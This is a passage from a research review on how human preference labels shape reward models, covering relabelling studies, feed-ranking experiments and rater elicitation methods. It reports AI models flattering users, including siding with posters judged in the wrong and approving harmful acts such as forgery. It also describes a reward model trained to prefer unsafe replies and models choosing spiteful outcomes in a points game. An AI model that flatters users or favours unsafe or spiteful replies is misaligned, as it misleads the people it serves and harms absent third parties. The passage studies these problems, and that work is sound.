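### Relabelling a thousand comparisons

Movva and colleagues also tested whether correcting the labels would change what a reward model learns. They ranked LMArena's comparisons by the strength of the refusal feature and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked, so that the refusal became the winner. They then trained a reward model, based on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, on the original labels and on versions with different numbers of reversals.

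Each reward model was tested on RewardBench 2, where it must give the best reply to each problem the highest score. Guessing would get 25% of the safety problems right. The model trained on the original labels got 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe replies. The model trained with 1,000 of those labels reversed got 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

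The reversed labels were a small part of the data, which came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. A small share of labels can evidently have a large effect when they all favour the same kind of response to similar requests. Rare labels that favour mocking successful people could also matter if they were similarly concentrated.

The researchers did not train an assistant with the corrected reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer an assistant's replies would become. They also recalculated LMArena's ranking of AI models with the 1,000 labels reversed. The scores of 16 out of 30 models changed by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

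The researchers decided that refusing was right and changed the labels to match, without needing to know why users had voted that way. Developers could do the same for replies that mock third parties, if they can find those replies.

### Turning labels into written principles

An earlier method describes a dataset in whole sentences. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. It starts with the labels and searches for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices.

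A language model reads each pair along with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then uses each principle to vote on every pair, and the researchers compare its votes with the real labels. They rank the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the best few.

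The method was tested on artificial datasets whose principles were known. One of these rewarded false, useless and impolite answers, and a model given the recovered principles matched its labels much better than a model without them. Another test reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time when given principles learned from 65 pairs. The method can therefore recover principles that most people would reject, at least when these govern the whole dataset.

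The method would be less able to detect envy because, by default, it drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, and complaints about successful colleagues are probably much rarer than that. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that different lists of principles can fit the same labels, so the method could report a preference for jokes in general when annotators actually prefer belittling ones.

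Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the older method. The principles also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe replies. Movva and colleagues had a stake in the result, but they note that the older method tends to find broader principles and that the two could complement each other.

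### Toxicity in Anthropic's data

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of a sample of chosen and rejected replies from HH-RLHF. Most replies in both groups scored close to zero. The rejected ones had slightly more variable scores and more extreme values. Oprea and Bâra conclude from this that raters are more likely to reject toxic replies, but they give no figure for the size of the difference. Positive sentiment and polite wording barely predicted the labels; their correlations with being chosen were about 0.017 and −0.007, respectively.

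This agrees with the preference for neutral, non-profane replies that Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset. HH-RLHF's raters could still be hostile, though, and developers who removed only the labels that favour toxic text could miss hostile ones, as one of Oprea and Bâra's own examples shows. A user asks for pranks to play on "a nerd at school". The rejected reply suggests filling the nerd's locker with dog poop. The chosen reply suggests finding someone gullible, convincing him that he is about to win the lottery, and tricking him into handing over his wallet or phone.

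The chosen reply has cleaner language but arguably a worse plan. Both replies would harm a third party, the boy, so the rater's label would favour harming him whichever she picked. She may have wanted to spare him the more disgusting prank, or she may have preferred to see him robbed. A toxicity score can't distinguish these motives, and a filter based on it would probably keep this label.

Envy can also influence a label when neither response contains a hostile word. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write a reference for a successful employee. One draft describes the sales records she broke, and the other calls her pleasant and punctual. An envious rater might prefer the second because it would help the employee less, but another rater might prefer it because it is shorter. Toxic language also appears in responses whose labels have nothing to do with envy, such as obscene stories that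 LMArena users voted for. Filtering by toxicity would therefore remove many labels that don't reflect envy and leave many that do.

### How a shift in raters' condition would reach the reward model

Properties of the text may also be the wrong place to look if the problem lies with the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing changes in raters' condition, such as stress after reading disturbing material. They assume that a fraction f of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that this state raises the probability of choosing a certain reply by δ. If the reply would otherwise win with probability p₀, it now wins with probability

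p = p₀ + f·δ

Suppose that a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than other raters to choose a comforting reply. A comforting reply that would otherwise win half of its comparisons then wins 53%, and a reward model that fits these labels exactly scores it about 0.12 higher than the alternative. In the simplified model of training described earlier, this difference raises the odds of the comforting reply by about a quarter when the drift penalty λ is 0.5, and more than triples them when λ is 0.1.

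The calculation would give the same figures for envy as for stress if a fifth of labels came from envious raters who were 15 points more likely to pick the mockery.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also resemble one another, which makes a shift harder to detect without reducing its expected size. The framework uses the standard formula for clustered samples, D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who give one label each provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. For an estimate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and about 7.2 points with 48, which would make a three-point shift hard to distinguish from chance.

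Ordinary quality checks might not correct a bias that all the raters share. Excluding raters who disagree with their colleagues doesn't remove it. Developers usually test a reward model on labels held back from training, but if the same raters supplied those labels, a model that has learned their bias will look more accurate.

All of these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured ρ among such raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from those who compare replies. The framework makes five predictions, including that raters' preference for unconditional reassurance grows as they see more distressing material. Only companies with private records of what each rater has read could test this prediction.

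The researchers also plan a pilot study to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Three versions of Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training, would each answer 200 requests five times. The pilot would not test whether raters' stress caused any difference between the versions.

This kind of audit would look for changes over time, such as labels that drift during a long session or shift suddenly after the employer changes a policy. It might detect resentment that followed a pay cut, but it would miss envy that stayed constant throughout a rater's work.

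### Labels about who gets a kidney

Some datasets are meant to collect raters' judgements about other people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses people's preferences about allocating kidneys, distributing charitable food and deciding whom to save in trolley problems, along with preferences about chatbot replies. Someone who says which of two patients should get a kidney is normally neither of them, so her preference is external in Dworkin's sense. If developers removed every other-regarding preference from the kidney data, the only labels left would be those of any patients who were judging their own cases.

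A defender of Dworkin could answer that such labels are evidence about what is fair, not wishes that a system should satisfy. But the usual training methods do not distinguish between the two, and neither does the formula Wojtowicz and colleagues use. They measure each participant's welfare by how well the system's decisions match her preferences, compared with choosing at random, and then add up the results. In the hospital case, if only the neighbours and friends supplied labels, the total would include their satisfaction but not what the treatment is worth to Ann and Ben. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that limit how much any individual or group can lose, but here the formula still counts losses only for people whose preferences it includes.

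Harsanyi's narrower exclusion would leave most allocation labels in place, because a person can favour one patient without wishing the other harm. But some of those labels could still reflect envy. A rater who gives the kidney to the poorer patient may think the richer one has other options, or may enjoy seeing a rich man go without, and the label is the same either way. Researchers could distinguish these motives by adding a second kidney, like the second dose in the hospital case, and seeing whether the rater would leave it unused.

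### Looking for envy directly

Movva and colleagues list 160 features across their seven datasets, and none mentions envy or schadenfreude or describes a reply that belittles a successful person. Envy is also missing from the principles that Findeis and colleagues tested in their artificial datasets, from Oprea and Bâra's toxicity scores, and from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposed measures.

This is weak evidence that envy is rare. With only 32 features per dataset, an audit tends to find the most common differences between replies. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, interpretable ones rose from 24 to 72. The audits also did not examine whether the people discussed in the replies were better off than the raters, so they could at most have found that raters like to see successful people belittled.

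Even that would be useful to know, and existing tools can test it. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen features in advance and had a language model mark which reply in each pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The same model could mark replies that belittle somebody and requests in which that person is doing better than the user. Researchers could then use the existing labels to check whether raters choose belittling replies more often when that person is doing better.

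Sampling pairs at random would be an inefficient way to measure how often raters prefer responses that belittle a more successful person. If one pair in a hundred involved such belittling, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the estimated win rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Movva and colleagues left out features that appeared in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, so they would have excluded one this rare. A better audit would search the whole dataset for suitable requests or collect new ones. It would also need information about the raters, because a person who is more successful than the user may not be more successful than the rater.

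## Clicks, ratings and model behaviour in deployed systems

Social media companies, like AI companies, train systems on people's choices. A feed's ranking algorithm predicts which posts a user will respond to and shows those first. A click or a reply is therefore used much like a preference label, although nobody has asked the user which post is better. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. A reply counts as a reply whether the user is furious with the author or enjoys seeing him attack someone she dislikes.

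Researchers have measured how deployed systems handle hostility, but the hostility they studied in feeds was political and may have little to do with envy.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

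The recent tweets are a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so only the difference between the two sets can be due to the algorithm.

The algorithm's political tweets expressed more hostility towards the author's opponents than recent political tweets did, by 0.24 standard deviations. If each tweet counted as either hostile or not, and a fifth of the recent ones were hostile, that would be an increase of about ten percentage points. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

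Users did not particularly want these tweets. They rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06), but its political tweets lower than the recent ones (0.18). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Time spent and survey answers are both elicited preferences, in the sense introduced earlier, and for political tweets they conflict.

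Ranking may also change what people write, because an author who notices what gets attention may write more of it. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) studied Twitter before it became X and found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility. They attribute this less to the accounts' politics than to their more agitating posts and the attention they got from Elon Musk, the site's owner. Reinforcement learning has a more direct effect than ranking, because it changes the model that writes the replies.

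### Ranking by what readers say they want

If clicks reward hostility that readers don't want, one remedy is to ask readers what they do want. Milli and colleagues tried this on tweets they had already collected. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. For each person, they kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random.

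The new feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The new feeds also didn't differ significantly from the algorithm's in how they made readers feel about either side.

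These readers were choosing tweets for themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Goodin's claim that people launder their preferences when they decide things together. But it suggests that replacing clicks with considered ratings will not remove hostility towards people who don't get to rate. The evidence is limited because the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them.

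Milli and colleagues also tried a version that used hostility to break ties. Suppose a reader wants twelve of her twenty tweets, and three of those twelve are hostile. Choosing ten of the twelve at random for her feed would leave 2.5 hostile tweets on average, whereas putting the hostile ones last would leave one. The feed's total score is ten either way, so she loses nothing by her own ratings. This version greatly reduced hostile content and didn't increase readers' exposure to tweets from their own side. But it works only where readers are indifferent. If the reader had wanted just eight tweets, including the three hostile ones, all three would have stayed. Applied to preference labels, the same rule would let developers favour the kinder of two replies that raters like equally, but it would not change the outcome in the promotion case if seven raters in ten pick the mockery.

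### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A stronger measure is to demote hostile posts whether or not readers want them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this to people's real feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The details that follow come from a preprint of the same experiment, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

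The 1,256 people who finished the experiment were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained some politics. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About one post in ten met that threshold before the researchers changed anything.

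After three days, the extension began to move hostile posts down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group with unchanged feeds, and the changes lasted a week. Participants could still see demoted posts if they scrolled far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they avoided removing posts because of possible "censorship concerns".

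| Measure | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party a day later (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while reading the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Share of posts reposted, control and treated | 0.74% and 0.46% | 0.52% and 1.07% |
| Share of posts liked, control and treated | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |

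A change of two points out of 100 is small, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that partisan hostility in the United States took about three years to rise by that much. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the demoted posts, 0.15 to 4.06, only just excludes zero. The effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were reading and had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment also doesn't show whether the warmer feelings lasted. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on partisan hostility.

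None of the differences in reposts, likes or time spent on X was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on use is probably small. The figures in the last two rows make that less certain, because all four differences are in the direction one would expect if hostile posts attract responses, and people who saw fewer of them reposted over a third less. The researchers chose the experiment's size to detect changes in feelings, so it may have missed a drop in use that a company would notice. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

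This experiment tested down-weighting hostile content directly, and it worked without anyone having to find out why people read such posts. The language model judged the text, much as Movva and colleagues judged refusals when they relabelled LMArena's data. But the extension acted after X's algorithm had ranked the posts, which makes it what Goodin calls an output filter. A post that expressed three of the eight attitudes stayed where the algorithm had put it. The experiment can't show whether down-weighting labels before training would catch more of this milder hostility.

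### Chatbots that side with the user

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe someone who isn't there to answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, took the user's side across 11,587 requests. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

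Some of the requests came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models approved 47% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a user keeps someone waiting out of spite, and a flattering reply might encourage him or help him do it. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiments on how people react to such replies don't depend on any particular model.

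Three experiments involved a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to side with them or not.

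Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the approving source more and were more willing to use it again. Approval made them surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. This willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. Half of the messages from people who had read an approving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. The effects on judgement were much the same when participants believed that a person had written the reply.

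The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approving. So part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was in the wrong, and some participants may have had little to apologise for.

Each participant judged only one kind of reply, so these ratings are not preference labels, but they allow a rough estimate of how often raters would prefer an approving reply. In the third experiment, approving replies scored 0.46 higher on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, judging from the confidence interval. If raters picked whichever reply they would have scored higher, the approving one would win about 59% of comparisons. In the simplified model of training described earlier, training on those comparisons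 would double the odds of an approving reply when λ is 0.5 and multiply them by about 40 when λ is 0.1. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, but they did not train a model to test this.

### How ratings can hurt an absent person without envy

A user can prefer a flattering reply without wishing anyone else harm. Suppose a man cancels dinner an hour beforehand and asks a chatbot whether he owes his friend an apology. One reply says he had every right to look after himself. The other says she had probably finished cooking. Suppose the first reply is worth 2 to him and −3 to his friend, because she never gets an apology, while the second is worth 1 to him and 0 to her. The second reply has the higher total, 1 compared with −1, but the man still rates the first higher.

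Neither a filter for envy nor Dworkin's much broader rule would remove this rating, since a wish to hear that one was right is a personal preference. Dworkin's rule would even discard the rating of a user who preferred the second reply for his friend's sake. The damage comes from counting only one of the two people affected, and it would remain even if no user felt any ill will.

Filtering the text of the replies wouldn't necessarily help. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A filter for insults to third parties won't catch a reply that leaves the other person out.

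The same wish for approval could explain some labels that seem to reflect envy. In the promotion case, the mocking reply belittles the colleague, but it also implies that the user deserved the job. Developers could add a third reply that says only that the user deserved the job. If users like that reply as much as the mocking one, they probably want reassurance, and mocking the colleague adds little to the reply's appeal. Paid raters might respond the same way, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments rated approving replies higher even though the quarrels were not their own.

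### Envy-like choices by language models

Envy in preference labels might also show up in the behaviour of the models trained on them. In *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), eight language models played a game in which each chose how many points to give itself and another model. One version of the game had these options:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other model | Lead |
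|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

Option A is best for both players, so a selfish model and a generous one should both choose it. Each step down the table lowers the model's score and lowers its rival's score by more. A person with the average dislike of inequality that Nunnari and Pozzi found would also choose A, valuing it at about 4.1, compared with 3.0 for B.

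Each model chose three times, first without any information about the competition. The researchers then told it whether it was ahead or behind, and by how much, and let it change its answer. Finally, they told it what the other model had supposedly chosen and let it change again. They made up the other model's move, so no two models played each other. The game had three versions, with 896 conversations in each.

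According to Ramamoorthy and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick was the most envious, and sometimes accepted a loss to impose a large penalty on its rival. Grok 3 mini mostly sought points for itself. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to their rival's actions. Mistral Small 3.2 was the most cooperative.

Some of these descriptions are hard to reconcile with the models' choices. In another version of the game, option A again gave the two models 5 and 7 points, and option B gave them 4 and 2. Mistral reliably chose B, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues credit it with fairness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, but the researchers suggest that these models' ethical language may hide competitiveness. Claude justified B by saying that both models would gain, although both would have gained more from A.

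The scoring has problems too. Despite its name, the "self-first" measure is the share of available points that a model gives up, so a model that takes as much as it can scores zero. Another measure compares the model's lead with the largest lead on offer. In the version shown in the table, Claude and DeepSeek still chose B, but their scores on this measure fell because C and D now offered bigger leads. The researchers nevertheless interpret the lower scores as less concern about being ahead.

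The game also can't show whether a model wants a lead out of envy or for some other reason. The instructions described the game as an evaluation out of 100 points, which a model could reasonably take to mean that it should try to beat its rival. Qwen 3's behaviour might be retaliation in a person, because it gave up four points to lower its rival's score only after learning that the rival had made an aggressive move.

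The researchers also adapted four questionnaires about envy in people. On one, the models' average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7, which would indicate strong envy in a person. Gemini wrote that it was "infuriating" that a lesser model could surpass it. When asked directly whether they were envious, the models mostly answered that they were not. On a questionnaire about work, the answers that measure constructive envy in people followed almost the opposite pattern in the models, with an average correlation of −0.80. Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude that the models fail to turn envy into self-improvement. They acknowledge that the questionnaire's validity for language models is unproven, and it may not measure the same thing in them as in people.

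Even a clear finding of envy-like behaviour wouldn't show where the behaviour came from. Before preference training, models learn from human writing that is full of rivalry, so a model told that a competitor is ahead may continue the story as a human author would. Ramamoorthy and colleagues note that the eight models differ in both their training data and their RLHF, so a difference between Llama and Mistral could come from either. They didn't examine any model's preference labels or test the same model before and after preference training. Their results are therefore compatible with Llama's labels containing no envy and Mistral's containing a great deal.

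## Asking people questions that leave out their own stake

Audits and reranking deal with hostility after people have expressed it. Developers could instead change the question so that envy is less likely to affect the answer. They could ask people to choose before they know how the choice will affect them, or ask people it won't affect. They could also train raters to compare replies in a particular way, or ask what value lies behind a choice. Researchers have tried all four methods, but not with the aim of removing envy from preference labels.

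### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a game. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

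Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. In most versions, participants believed that the other three players were people, though a computer controlled them. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and each participant chose the rule it would follow. One rule had the assistant collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the dense fields, and the other had it help the players in the sparse fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards.

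The researchers also tested whether participants would stick with their choices. After the round, each participant got a new random field and said which rule they would want in another, hypothetical round. The interesting cases are the participants who had benefited from their chosen rule but would now lose by it.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that no longer paid |
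|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the game | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Same as study 1, with more people | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Participants played the game live | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The odds ratios compare people behind the veil with people who knew their field. If a quarter of the informed group chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 9.3 would mean that 76% did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 2.2 would mean 42%. DeepMind (2023), the company behind the research, describes one chart as showing that almost three-quarters did so behind the veil. Its figures for the informed group conflict, suggesting either about a quarter or a little over a third.

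In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now had a reason to switch, 66% of those behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the informed group. For choices to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. Part of the difference may be that informed participants in sparse fields who chose to help sparse fields were also helping themselves, so they had a reason to change their minds when they moved to dense ones. Keeping the old rule in a hypothetical round also cost nobody any money.

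People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In study 1, by one statistical measure, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. But participants gave these explanations after seeing the results of the round, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons. In an article for Nautilus, the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

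### Envy behind the veil

Behind the veil, an envious person has no particular rival to envy, because she may turn out to be the one who is ahead. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what Rawls hides from people, including their own and everyone else's status, wealth, abilities and psychological dispositions. On this description, they wouldn't know whether they were envious. The harvesting game hid only which field was theirs, so participants still knew their own temperaments.

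An envious person who knows her own temperament can foresee that she will feel envy if she ends up behind. Suppose Alice, from the earlier example, has an equal chance of two positions, with well-being h in the better one and l in the worse one. She cares about the other person at C and feels envy at strength E when behind. Ignoring any attitude to risk, her expected utility is the average of the two cases:

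½[l + C·h − E·(h − l)] + ½[h + C·l] = ½[(1 + C − E)·h + (1 + C + E)·l]

With C = 0.5 and E = 0.25, the worse position gets 1.4 times the weight of the better one. Alice would therefore choose to help whoever is worse off, even if that lowered the total somewhat, partly because she expects to feel envy if she is that person. So even behind the veil, we can't tell how much of her choice comes from envy and how much from extra concern for whoever is worse off. Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that people behind the veil feel no envy.

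The veil does make people less willing to harm anyone. When Alice knows she is worse off, she wants the other person to have less if E is greater than C. Behind the veil, she wants the better position to be worse only if E is greater than 1 + C. If C = 0.5 and E = 0.8, an Alice who knows she is worse off would be glad to see the other person lose an hour of free time, but behind the veil she would not want the better-off person to lose one.

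Unlike Weidinger and colleagues' participants, raters already know their own position and can't forget it. A user who has just lost a promotion to a colleague knows which of the two he is. A developer could ask him which reply he would want an assistant to write if he had an equal chance of being either man, but the user would have to imagine not knowing.

### Choosing for two strangers

Another approach is to ask people who have no position at all. In Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, participants recruited online acted as a hotel manager and chose one drink for two guests to share. They saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and made 20 such choices. One set of options looked like this:

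| Drink | Enjoyment of the less happy guest | Enjoyment of the happier guest | What it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | Keeps the guests most equal |
| Second | 5 | 8 | Makes the less happy guest as happy as possible |
| Third | 4 | 11 | Produces the highest total |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | Makes one guest as happy as possible |

The researchers then estimated which of these four aims best fitted each person's choices. In the basic version, raising the happiness of the worse-off guest fitted best for 83% of the 36 participants, and equality for only 6%. Someone who simply dislikes gaps would choose the first drink, although both guests would enjoy the second one more. Most participants put the worse-off guest first without levelling down, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove envy but keep concern for the worse-off.

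Helping the worse-off guest was also the aim that best fitted most participants' choices when a robot served the drinks (63%), and when it served friends (83%) or strangers (71%). In another version, participants were themselves one of the guests but didn't know which. Only 48% fitted that aim best, while 27% fitted the aim of making one guest as happy as possible and 18% the aim of getting the highest total. Some explained their choices as gambles, with remarks such as "one of us might as well be very happy". People in the other versions talked more about fairness and balance.

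This can be consistent with Weidinger and colleagues' finding that the veil makes people *more* likely to help the worst-off, because they compared the veil with knowing one's place, whereas Gates and colleagues compared it with having no place. The two results would both be possible if people help the worst-off most when they have no stake, less when their stake is unknown, and least when they know it. The difference between the versions of the drinks task was not statistically significant overall, and each version had only 33 to 36 participants. But Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), who surveyed experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, also report that people's preferences behind a veil do not match their preferences as a planner deciding for others.

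A paid rater in the promotion case is like the hotel manager in that neither reply affects her, but she hears only the user's side and may take it. Showing her the colleague's side, or asking her to rate how each man would feel about each reply, would make her task more like the manager's. Gates and colleagues deliberately left out merit, friendship and spite, and they describe AI advisers as free from spite, though an assistant trained on spiteful labels might not be.

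### Training raters and rewording the question

Training a reward model requires an assumption about how people's preferences determine their choices. When people choose differently, researchers usually change the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose instead. Their participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point per move, gained one per coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

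People can compare routes by the points each has earned so far, or by regret, the researchers' term for how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that stops for a coin may have more points after a few moves than one heading straight for the destination, even though the second vehicle's moves were better. The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried to steer different groups towards one method or the other.

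| Change | People in each group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figure beside each route | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people in one game, then switch to another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small but significant | Slight, not significant |

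Displaying the figures worked even though nobody told participants to use them. But the researchers could display them only because they had set the scoring rules, and nobody has a true score for a reply about a colleague. Training is more practical, though it may not carry over to new tasks. People who learned to calculate regret in one game reported more trouble concentrating in the next, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

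Small changes in wording can also have unexpected effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards adding up points, as intended. In a version of the game with random jumps, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider how well a route was likely to turn out. It didn't significantly do that, but it did significantly move them towards judging the quality of decisions. A developer who adds a sentence about kindness to raters' instructions should therefore test its effect, because raters might choose blander replies about everything.

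When people's choices agreed more closely with the intended method, the reward model was usually better, but not always. People trained to add up points did so more reliably, yet the reward model that learned from their choices did comparatively poorly. A similar intervention against envy would have to improve the reward model as well as the labels.

The experiments did not involve envy or any other feeling about people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they wanted to change how people use a reward function, not the function itself. Similar training might therefore correct envy that distorts a rater's judgement, but not envy that is part of what she wants. Language-model training also usually involves single replies, for which the study's two methods of comparison tend to give the same result.

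### Asking for the value behind a choice

A developer could ask people what makes a reply better instead of asking which reply is better. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method for this called Moral Graph Elicitation. The paper defines a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well, rather than just a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

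The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and told a chatbot what an assistant should consider in answering. When people replied with slogans, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about someone they admired. It then summarised what they paid attention to on a "values card", which they could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

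Next, participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, which passes support along chains of arrows. If one participant considers A wiser than B, and another considers D wiser than A, the first judgement also supports D.

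In the promotion case, a rater who picked the mockery might say that she was standing by a disappointed friend. In a story, someone with that value might come to see that standing by a friend includes helping him work out what to do next. If most participants found this wiser, the graph would support the helpful reply for people disappointed at work, without anyone diagnosing the rater's motive. Her loyalty would remain in the graph, ranked below this fuller version of it.

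Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. When people saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. These figures show that people accepted the process and the graph, but not that they would like an assistant trained on it, because Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained one.

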